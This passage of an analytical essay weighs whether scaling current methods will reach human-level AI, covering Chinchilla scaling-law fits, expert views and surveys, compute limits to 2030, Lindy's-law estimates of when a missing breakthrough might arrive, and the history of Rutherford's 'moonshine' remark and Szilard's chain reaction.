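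Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many weights. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

### What ten times more weights and data would buy

The constants depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to results on C4, a large collection of web pages, and obtained E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and α = β ≈ 0.353. With those values, multiplying Chinchilla's weights and data by ten has this effect:

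| | Chinchilla's scale | Ten times the weights and data | No limit on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | – |
| Error from limited size | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Error from limited text | 0.077 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Loss | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Typical probability given to the actual next token | 13.2% | 14.4% | 15.4% |

The last row is e^−L, the geometric mean of the probabilities.

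A hundred times the compute therefore reduces the loss by only about 4%, because most of the loss is E, which no model can remove. The removable part falls by 56%. Halving the removable part takes about seven times the weights and seven times the data, so about 50 times the compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 50-fold increase takes just under three years.

Researchers have since found problems with the original fit. Hoffmann's team estimated the best balance of size and text in three ways. In two of them, the best size grew roughly as the square root of compute (exponents of 0.50 and 0.49). The third, which used the formula, gave 0.46 and a range of 0.454 to 0.455. That range is implausibly narrow, since it excludes both of the other estimates. For Gopher's compute, this fit recommended only 40 billion weights, whereas the 2023 refit, which sets α equal to β, recommends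 70 billion. This matters because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio of text to weights hardly changes as compute grows when α and β are about equal. It stays at around 20 tokens per weight, though developers often use far more text to get a small model that takes less compute to run.

The formula also extrapolates badly, which is a more serious problem for long-range forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used it to predict the loss of larger training runs from smaller ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula is still good for deciding how to divide a compute budget, but it is much less reliable for predicting the loss of a model trained with 10,000 times the compute.

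### Lower loss and new abilities

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only a model's average error in predicting text (its loss), while human-level AI is judged by the tasks a system can do. Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether a proof is valid, and a model's chance of getting that token right rises from 50% to 99%. This large improvement at proofs would lower the average loss by only about 0.00007 nats per token. Better prediction of unrelated text, such as football reports, could lower the loss much more.

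Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but did not always reason better. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%, yet it did worse at mathematical induction and at judging logical arguments. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because individual tests can be small.

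Abilities can also arrive sooner than people expect. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla beat that more than a year early. The forecasters could have used the formula to estimate how much the loss would fall, but not how many more exam questions a model would get right as a result.

If the loss fell all the way to E, the model would predict human writing as well as anything could. To continue a half-finished proof correctly, it would often have to work out the mathematics. But it would also predict people's mistakes, and it might still have learned little about tasks that leave almost no trace in text, like tying a knot. So the argument from the scaling law to human-level AI needs an additional premise about which abilities come with good prediction.

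### The Bitter Lesson and the sceptics' record

Supporters of scaling usually base that premise on history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Transformer describes one of the less successful methods that built in human knowledge. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, but the program lacked any knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words. Cyc, a huge knowledge base begun in the 1980s, received about $500 million over a decade, according to Sarma and colleagues. Language models later learned much everyday knowledge just by predicting text.

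The sceptics' record since then is poor. Even Kriuk, who argues that scale is not enough, accepts that bigger models gained several abilities that people had thought would require new architectures, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt and writing passable code. Bigger models have also disproved LeCun's prediction about the object on the table and much of what Russell said about language.

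This record is a good reason to hesitate before declaring that an ability needs a new idea. But it includes only the abilities that scaling has already produced. Sceptics have also complained for years that machines don't retain what they learn on a job and can't work in an unfamiliar kitchen, and those complaints are still accurate.

The Bitter Lesson favours methods that keep improving with compute, but it doesn't imply that any particular one will reach every ability at a feasible scale. Exhaustive search also improves with compute, but no feasible amount of compute would have been enough for it to master Go. Sutton himself doesn't think language models are the right method, so he is building agents that learn from their own experience.

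### "Scaling" now covers several methods

In 2020, scaling a language model meant training a larger network on more text. By 2026 developers were also scaling reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning, neither of which is in the 2022 formula. Since reinforcement learning on reasoning was a new method, the success of reasoning models doesn't show whether text prediction alone would have been enough.

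Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, acknowledges this breadth in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, where he says that scaling up "also involves innovation". That is a fair description of the work, but it makes the scaling hypothesis hard to test, because the hypothesis can never fail if every technique counts as scaling once it works.

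Whether more data and compute would be enough is a clearer question if the training recipe is held fixed. In 2026 that recipe is a transformer trained on text and images, then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and allowed to reason at length and use software. The claim that scaling this recipe would be enough is much more plausible than the 2020 version, because reinforcement learning can reward solutions that no person ever wrote down. But the new recipe depends on results that a program can check, a weakness the 2020 version didn't have. A company can test in seconds whether code runs, but may not know for five years whether a strategy was wise.

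Kriuk objects that no amount of scale lets a system change its own structure. A transformer with 70 billion weights is still a transformer, even if a problem would suit a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions). This objection isn't very convincing now that models can write a decision tree as a program and run it. More convincingly, he observes that building and operating a leading model in 2026 takes far more people than a narrow one did in 2016. These people choose the data, design the rewards and decide what to test, so their work accounts for some of what looks like the effect of scale.

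### What leading researchers believe

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of Kaplan's co-authors in 2020, is the clearest supporter of scaling among the heads of the big laboratories. Sarma and colleagues quote his 2024 statement that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and report that in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. He expects models that are good at coding and research to help produce the next generation, which then does the same. On this view, current methods can be incomplete as long as the models can find whatever is missing. Some sceptics reply that inventing a new architecture takes the kind of creative leap that current models can't reliably make.

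Hassabis leans slightly the other way. He told Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", and named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. He said it remains to be seen whether scaling existing ideas will be enough, but that if pushed he would "probably" side with those who think breakthroughs are needed. He is certain that large models will be a key component of the final system, and rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

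Hassabis's demanding definition explains some of this. It requires a system to have every cognitive ability people have, including the ability to invent something like general relativity, as well as physical skill. He estimates that such a system is five to ten years away.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March 2026 that he would "bet there is another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as the transformer's over LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus contrasts this with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the words Marcus quotes don't support his title, because Altman bet that a better architecture exists without saying that human-level AI requires one. An architecture that reached the same abilities with a tenth of the compute would fit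 his prediction and still be a refinement.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and his work on AlexNet helped start the enthusiasm for scale, so he is harder to dismiss as a habitual sceptic. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. *Transformer* quotes him as saying that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

Marcus takes all this as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling. He has long held that scaling "would not lead to AGI", and adds that "it hasn't". He is right that several leaders now speak more openly about new ideas. But the absence of AGI so far is a weak argument against scaling while the systems are still improving quickly, and his claim that Hassabis is "no longer on board" overstates what Hassabis said.

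These people also have commercial reasons for what they say. Amodei sells the models that scaling produces. Hassabis presents Google's large research staff as an advantage in finding new ideas, and Sutskever has left OpenAI to run a rival company. A survey of researchers with less at stake might be more informative.

### The AAAI survey

The most widely cited survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which published it in a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, including Russell. About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. Two-thirds of all respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research.

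AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may well come from a far smaller group than the 475 researchers TechSpot attributed it to. Researchers with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to choose that topic.

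The question's wording is ambiguous. TechSpot describes it as asking about adding computing power and data to current models, but "current AI approaches" could also include reinforcement learning, tools and symbolic methods. The wording also doesn't specify a date or how big the missing ideas are. A respondent who expects human-level AI in 2032 after one modest invention and another who expects it in 2100 after ten major ones could both have ticked "very unlikely".

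The sample also seems to have been unusually sympathetic to symbolic AI. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. It isn't clear what half would mean here, but a language model later succeeded at the Mathematical Olympiad using only ordinary language, which counts against such a high figure. AAAI prepared the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing, so many respondents may since have changed their minds.

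Another survey is compatible with this result, although its headline figure looks different. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April that 51% of researchers agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. That question covered all future research, with no time limit, so someone who thinks several breakthroughs are missing but will eventually be found would agree with the majority in both surveys. Neither result is much evidence about whether scaling current methods would be enough. AAAI's 76% is best read as showing that doubts about scaling were mainstream among academics in early 2025.

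### Evidence that would move each side

Sarma and colleagues argue that training runs costing $10 billion or more will provide the most informative evidence. Higher benchmark scores won't settle much, because both supporters and skeptics of scaling expect them. Performance on tasks unlike anything in training, questions about cause and effect, and long problems with many steps will matter more. Skeptics should change their minds if the extra scale makes this performance robust, and supporters should change theirs if it stays brittle despite a massive increase in compute.

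Results so far are mixed. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 and in METR's time horizons support the view that more data and compute could be enough, at least for work on a computer, but the ordinary failures of robots favour the sceptics. Each side can also explain away some of the other's evidence. For example, a model that solves a new problem may have been trained on something similar among trillions of words. Sarma and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how to distinguish real generalization from very sophisticated interpolation between known examples.

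The next $10 billion model will probably differ from the last one in its training methods as well as its size, so it may be hard to tell which change caused any improvement. To separate the two effects, a laboratory would have to train a smaller model with the new methods and publish both sets of results. Laboratories already train smaller models to plan the large ones, but they have little commercial reason to publish the comparison.

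### How much further can scaling go by 2030?

Text is the first constraint. At 20 tokens per weight, a fourfold increase in compute requires twice as much text. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, so if the amount doubled every year, a model in 2030 would need about 360 trillion. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that there is "some truth" in this worry, but that developers can still get more out of the data they have. Models can also generate their own training data, which works best where a program can check the answers.

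The power and money that larger training runs need depend on how fast chips improve. Suppose the largest run of 2026 draws 100 megawatts and costs $1 billion, and that each year chips do 40% more calculation per watt and per dollar. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use 256 times as much. Chips would be about 3.8 times as efficient by then, so the run would need about 67 times the power and money. It would draw 6.7 gigawatts, about as much as six or seven large nuclear reactors produce, and cost $67 billion. Letting it run for twice as long would halve the power but not the cost.

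That is expensive but plausible. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, though much of that spending goes to serving users. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power and chip supplies would probably allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, more than 300,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. But if the first run cost $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the 2030 run would cost more than $300 billion. Growth at this rate therefore can't last much beyond 2030 unless AI earns enormous sums or chips improve much faster.

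By then, there may be little room left to improve text prediction. According to the refitted formula, a model with 256 times Chinchilla's weights and data would have removed about 86% of the removable loss. The formula is unreliable when extrapolated this far, and important abilities could depend on removing the last 14%, as in the example of the proof. Still, if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, C_max will probably be rising much more slowly, and further progress will depend far more on new ideas.

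## How long might a missing breakthrough take?

If growth in compute slows in the early 2030s, human-level AI may have to wait for ideas that nobody has had yet. Knowing that an idea is needed isn't enough to predict when somebody will have it, so human-level AI wouldn't necessarily be far off, although people often conclude that it must be.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, refused to draw that conclusion. Russell quotes a 1977 newspaper interview in which McCarthy said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He thought this would take between five and 500 years. He gave the same range in written answers for a 1987 interview, *AI: The Second Wave*. He explained that researchers had not yet formulated some of the conceptual problems, and that it had taken 100 years to get from Mendel's work on heredity to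 the genetic code.

McCarthy's range is very wide but still informative. If in 1977 he thought a wait of 5 to 50 years was as likely as one of 50 to 500, he was giving even odds of human-level AI by 2027.

### Scott Alexander's argument

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models can't reach human level, and asks how big a change of method would be needed. He expects human-level AI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with transformers and language models. So the missing idea might be as big as the transformer, from 2017, or at most as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

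Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The post calls this the default assumption under "true ignorance". Its example is a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. Someone who walks past and knows nothing else about geysers shouldn't expect to see an eruption that afternoon.

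For AI, the thing that has lasted is the gap since the last comparable advance. If that advance came *a* years ago, then

P(waiting longer than t years) = a / (a + t).

For the transformer, a = 9. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that the idea arrives within three years. For deep learning, a = 16, so the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance that the idea arrives within a little over five years.

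Alexander points out that people who think language models are enough for human-level AI also expect to wait about three to five years. He therefore thinks that even someone who is sure a new idea is missing has no good reason to think human-level AI is far off.

He also considers whether ideas get harder to find, but says that fields gain researchers as they age, which usually keeps the time between advances about the same. Since AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly help them, he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

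Finally, he argues that the big laboratories won't risk a different approach while language models keep improving. If improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try alternatives that people have already proposed. He thinks one will work and progress will resume where it left off. On this view, the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even if the current method eventually fails.

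### Where the formula comes from

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the formula from a search whose difficulty nobody knows. Suppose researchers find the idea at a constant rate *k*, and that at the start every value of *k* from zero up to some large maximum is equally likely. For a given *k*, the chance of finding nothing in *a* years is e^−ka, so a long search without success makes high values of *k* unlikely. Averaging the chance of a further *t* years without success over the remaining possibilities gives

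∫ a e^−ka e^−kt dk = a / (a + t).

The estimate gets longer with every year of waiting because the forecaster learns that the search was probably hard all along, not because the search has become harder. If nobody has found a successor to the transformer by 2033, *a* will be 16, and the median date will have moved from 2035 to 2049.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten found this absurd. One pointed out that a person who has waited 17 minutes at a stop where buses come every 20 minutes should expect a shorter remaining wait than when they arrived. That is true only because the person knows the timetable.

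Because *k* might be very close to zero, the formula allows for extremely long waits. With a = 9, there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. The average wait is infinite, but the median is still meaningful.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) reached an equivalent rule by assuming that an observer encounters something at a random moment in its lifetime. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows that the rule can't be universal. It would give a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150, because it ignores what we know about human lifespans. Researchers know much less about when ideas will arrive, but they aren't completely ignorant, so Alexander's figures are better as a starting point than as a forecast.

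### If several ideas are missing

Alexander's calculation is for one advance, whereas Russell thinks several are missing. As an illustration, suppose human-level AI needs two ideas as big as the transformer, and that researchers look for both at once. If the two searches are independent, the chance of having both within *t* years is

[t / (9 + t)]².

This probability reaches one quarter at nine years and one half at about 22 years, the median, when t / (9 + t) is about 0.707. For four ideas, the exponent is 4 instead of 2.

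Independence is probably too pessimistic. If one idea turns out to be easier than people feared, the others may be too, since the same researchers are looking for them with the same tools. To allow for this, suppose that all the missing ideas share one unknown rate *k*, and that the nine-year gap is the evidence about it. The chance of having two ideas within *t* years is then

2t² / [(9 + t)(9 + 2t)].

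| Ideas needed | Independent: 25% chance within | Independent: median | Shared difficulty: 25% chance within | Shared difficulty: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 years | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Two | 9 years | 22 years | 7 years | 16 years |
| Four | 22 years | 48 years | 11 years | 24 years |

If one discovery supplied all the missing abilities, the wait would fall back to nine years. Alexander's argument is therefore much less alarming to somebody who thinks four separate ideas are missing. But if their difficulty is shared, there is still a one-in-four chance of having all four by about 2037.

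### Which advances belong on the list?

The result depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning models (2024) and the training that turned language models into chatbots (2022). It leaves out backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each weight in a network, which became widely known in 1986.

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | Median wait |
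|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 13 years | 40 years |

The formula's estimate therefore depends on how one resolves the earlier dispute about what counts as a conceptual breakthrough. Someone who thinks reasoning models were one can expect another within two years, while someone who considers everything since 1986 a refinement should expect to wait until the 2060s.

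Several readers also complained that the method uses a single data point and ignores earlier gaps. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early type of neural network from 1967, and deep learning in 2010. If deep learning and the transformer are the only two advances of similar importance in the 59 years since 1967, such advances have come about once every 30 years. At that constant rate, the median wait for the next one would be about 20 years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within eight to nine years. But the gap before deep learning was 43 years and the gap between deep learning and the transformer was only seven, so a reader who sees acceleration would expect a much shorter wait.

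Alexander's argument also moves too quickly from *an* idea as big as the transformer to *the* idea that is missing. The next great advance might make models much cheaper to run, for example, and do nothing for continual learning. A small change to the formula covers this. If useful ideas arrive at *r* times the rate at which comparable advances have arrived so far, then

P(waiting longer than t years) = a / (a + rt).

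If only one in three advances of this size supplies the missing ability, r = 1/3, and the median for the transformer's rank rises from 9 years to 27. If faster research doubles the rate of such advances and every one supplies the missing ability, r = 2, and the median falls to 4.5 years.

### Do more researchers find ideas faster?

The evidence that more researchers find big ideas faster is weak. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls an AI researcher telling him that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely thanks to shared code. Yet in the researcher's view, this gain only kept progress roughly steady. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands, and this hasn't radically sped up its progress either.

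These examples fit Alexander's claim that growth in the field offsets the increasing difficulty of new ideas, but they don't support his further claim that the wait will probably be shorter than Lindy's law implies. His own point about incentives also counts against the second claim, because if the laboratories won't risk a new approach while language models are improving, most of the new researchers aren't looking for one.

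Symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence from explicit logic, shows how long a well-staffed field can go without a breakthrough it needs. In 1957 two of its pioneers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Thirty years later, McCarthy still thought common sense was possible for a computer "but not easy", and hoped to achieve it through better logic, but it eventually came from language models.

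Applied to this problem in 1960, four years after the conference that founded the field, Lindy's law would have given even odds of an answer by 1964. Applied in 1987, it would have given even odds by 2018, which is close to when language models began to pick up everyday knowledge from text. So the rule did badly early on and well later, as we would expect if the problem was hard from the start.

The history also bears on Alexander's prediction that laboratories could replace a failed method within months. Symbolic AI researchers had plenty of proposals for decades, and none of them worked. But neural networks were among the ideas rejected in that period, and they mainly lacked data and compute. A laboratory could find out very quickly if the next method also just needs more compute, but even the largest data centre in the world won't make the old proposals work if the right method hasn't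 been invented yet.

### What AI systems add to the search

Anthropic has published measurements of how much Claude contributes to its research. According to Wiblin, Claude writes 80% of the code that the company adds to its shared software, and each employee delivers eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude succeeds at about 75% of difficult, open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months before.

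Writing code is a large part of running an experiment, but deciding which experiment to run is closer to finding an idea. Anthropic tested AI's ability to choose research directions, using past decisions by its own researchers. When the researchers believed they had gone in the wrong direction, its Mythos model proposed a better one 64% of the time, compared with only 20% for AI when they believed they had chosen well. The 64% is less impressive than it looks, because the company picked cases in which people had made mistakes. AI systems that knew how the research had turned out also judged the proposals, whereas a researcher who gets the same advice beforehand has to work out which suggestions are good.

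OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about equal distances is better evidence of originality. Wiblin says the model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture, ruled out all but one, and pursued it. Mathematicians had mostly missed this approach because they believed the conjecture was true. The proof also used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and was so laborious that one person who had started on the same approach gave up.

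Wiblin doesn't count this as a flash of insight, and says he would be more impressed if a model suddenly saw a whole problem in a new way. That standard may be too high, since, as he says, mathematicians also usually make progress by applying familiar tools. Russell thought the missing idea about abstract actions might come from combining existing ideas in the right way. A system that has read the whole literature and doesn't get bored is well suited to finding an idea like that. It is less clear that it could invent a concept that can't be built from ideas already in the literature.

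An independent measure shows little sign so far that AI is speeding up the whole process. Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into an index of what the best models can do. Wiblin says the index began rising two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but has kept about the same pace since. Anthropic's version of the index jumped when Mythos appeared and then went back to rising at its earlier pace, even though the company's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin thinks the jump came from the model's size.

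An index of benchmark scores could easily miss an important idea that hasn't yet improved any model. AI help may also be offsetting the growing difficulty of the problems. But if Claude had made Anthropic's research several times faster, the company's models should have been improving faster than before, and by mid-2026 they weren't.

Part of the reason is probably that experiments need chips as well as programmers. Wiblin reads Anthropic's documents as showing that the company considers compute a much more important input than staff. A thousand automated researchers would still have to share the same data centres. They would help most with ideas that small experiments can test, and least with ideas that work only in very large models. An *r* somewhat above 1 therefore seems reasonable for the next few years. A much higher figure would require AI to be good at judging ideas before anyone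 uses compute to test them.

### From an idea to its effect

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, its first big commercial success. Alexander argues that the next gap will be shorter, because developers spent most of those five years scaling up. If someone finds a better method in 2030, a laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a model on the scale of the human brain.

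He is probably right that the delay will be shorter, but not all of those five years went into building bigger models. Researchers also had to discover how to train a model to hold a useful conversation, which he lists as a separate landmark. New methods could also face delays that extra compute wouldn't remove. A method for continual learning might need months of real work before anyone could tell whether it was any good, and one for robots might need data that nobody has collected.

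A two-year delay moves the single-idea estimate from 2035 to 2037, and a five-year delay moves it to 2040. If two independent ideas are needed, the same delays give dates of about 2050 and 2053.

It takes longer still for a capable system to change how people work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. He mentions regulation as the main reason for a long delay, but says it has set even Waymo back only about five years.

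### How the estimates compare with current forecasts

Forecasters don't usually assume that human-level AI requires a new idea, so their predicted dates account for the possibility that current methods are enough. They also define human-level AI in different ways.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin (July 2026) | AI fully automates AI research and development | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028, but could take until the mid-2030s |
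| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI has every human cognitive ability, including major scientific invention, and physical skill | Five to ten years away |
| Toby Ord (July 2026) | Transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | Likely a decade away |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |

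Alexander's median of 2034 for knowledge work is slightly earlier than the 2035 he gets for the next idea as big as the transformer. These dates are consistent because he thinks language models may well be enough. Someone certain that they aren't should expect a later date, though perhaps only a few years later if one idea is missing. The survey's 2047 is only coincidentally close to the 2048 that Lindy's law gives for two independent ideas. The researchers were judging a much harder target, and they answered before reasoning models existed.

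Ord gives his estimate in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), where he also says that using AI to improve AI might not work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that when experts disagree for so long, people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of picking a side. He also shows how quickly opinion can move, noting that in five years the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five.

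Wiblin has also changed his mind, bringing his own dates forward by about a year. In late 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents would remain unreliable until somebody solved continual learning or made another major advance. Within about two months, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although as far as Wiblin could tell, there had been no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. The length of the wait is therefore uncertain partly because the missing idea may not be necessary, and for work on a computer, forecasters have recently overestimated the need for one.

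## Does the history of the chain reaction support the analogy?

Russell bases his warning that a missing idea could arrive at any moment on the events of two days in 1933. He told getAbstract that on 11 September Rutherford "stated categorically that extracting atomic energy was impossible", and that on 12 September Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. The story is broadly true, but Rutherford's best-known remark was narrower than Russell's version, and Szilard's invention couldn't work until other people had discovered fission.

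### What did Rutherford call moonshine?

Rutherford was speaking in Leicester at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The year before, two physicists in his Cambridge laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had built a machine that fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium and split some of its nuclei in two. Newspapers predicted boundless energy and the end of manual labour.

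Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles). But nuclei are tiny, and they repel protons because both have a positive charge, so only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, according to a 1936 lecture by Rutherford. If each proton carried 1 million electron volts, the machine would have used about six million times as much energy as the splits released.

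*Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024) quotes the next day's report in *The Times*, in which Rutherford called this a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery, quotes a more careful version, in which he dismissed only what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

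Other reports omitted this qualification. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported in New Zealand that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called them "the merest moonshine".

With the qualification, Rutherford was right, and firing protons at lithium has never become a source of power. Europhysics News (2011) points out that his remark is true of a single reaction and that changing the situation takes a chain reaction. But he didn't always qualify it. *Lord Rutherford of Nelson, His 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2008) quotes a talk from 1933 in which he doubted that people would "ever" control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. Russell's version is therefore unfair to the famous remark, but it does fit something else Rutherford said that year.

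The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy, and that his later denials were a deliberate policy to "disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes Jenkin's conclusion.

Rutherford took the possibility seriously. In 1916 he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. The London Review of Books' *Lab Lib* says that Wilson's biography demolishes the "myth" that Rutherford failed to foresee practical uses.

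None of this shows that he was concealing anything. In the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find an efficient way to produce them in quantity. He would probably not have pointed to the neutron in public if he were trying to keep a weapon secret. A reader of Backreaction also objected that most scientists are too ambitious to suppress a huge discovery. Badash and colleagues' simpler explanation is that wild speculation in the newspapers irritated him. That seems more likely, though his hint to Hankey is hard to explain if he thought the whole subject was nonsense.

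If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public forecasts didn't match his private beliefs. That would make him a poor example of an expert taken by surprise, and so weaker support for Russell's argument.

### Szilard's idea lacked an element

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had left Berlin within days of the Reichstag fire in February 1933 and was in London, helping organize support for refugee academics. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and atomic bombs later destroy the world's great cities.

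Szilard later recalled that the idea came to him as a traffic light changed and he crossed a London street. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Because neutrons have no electric charge, nuclei don't repel them. Szilard realized that if neutrons could split some element, and it released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

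Cartwright says this happened within a day of the speech, but that isn't certain. According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard first went to Cambridge and proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction that used protons and alpha particles (helium nuclei). This had no chance of working, and Szilard told a friend that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". Badash and colleagues think the rebuff may have turned his attention to neutrons. If so, the interval was longer than Russell's version allows.

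In the spring of 1934 Szilard filed the first of several British patent applications. He then assigned the chain-reaction patent to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, to keep it from being published. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

Szilard had not found an element that would sustain a chain reaction. He wrongly believed beryllium would work, and British physicists showed no enthusiasm for testing the elements one by one. Indium looked promising for a while but also failed. In late December 1938, after five years, he wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

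That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the reaction he needed. They had been bombarding uranium with neutrons and expected to produce radium. When they separated the chemicals, the radioactivity stayed with the barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, worked out the explanation over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch. A uranium nucleus behaves rather like a drop of liquid. When it absorbs a neutron, it can stretch until the repulsion between its positively charged ends breaks it in two. They calculated that each break would release about 200 million electron volts, and Frisch detected the fragments on 13 January 1939.

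Physicists could have discovered fission years earlier. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and thought it was making new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might instead be breaking into several large pieces. But according to Badash and colleagues, no scientist was ready to believe that an atom could do this. When Frisch explained fission to Niels Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

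Szilard heard the news in the United States, where he now lived. In late January he cabled London to say that the Admiralty should ignore his letter.

### The multiplication factor

Even after the discovery of fission, a chain reaction might have been impossible. It depended on how many neutrons each fission released and on what happened to them. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, while impurities absorb others, and uranium itself can absorb a neutron without splitting. If ν is the average number of neutrons released per fission, and *p* is the chance that a given neutron causes another fission, then the multiplication factor is

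k = ν × p.

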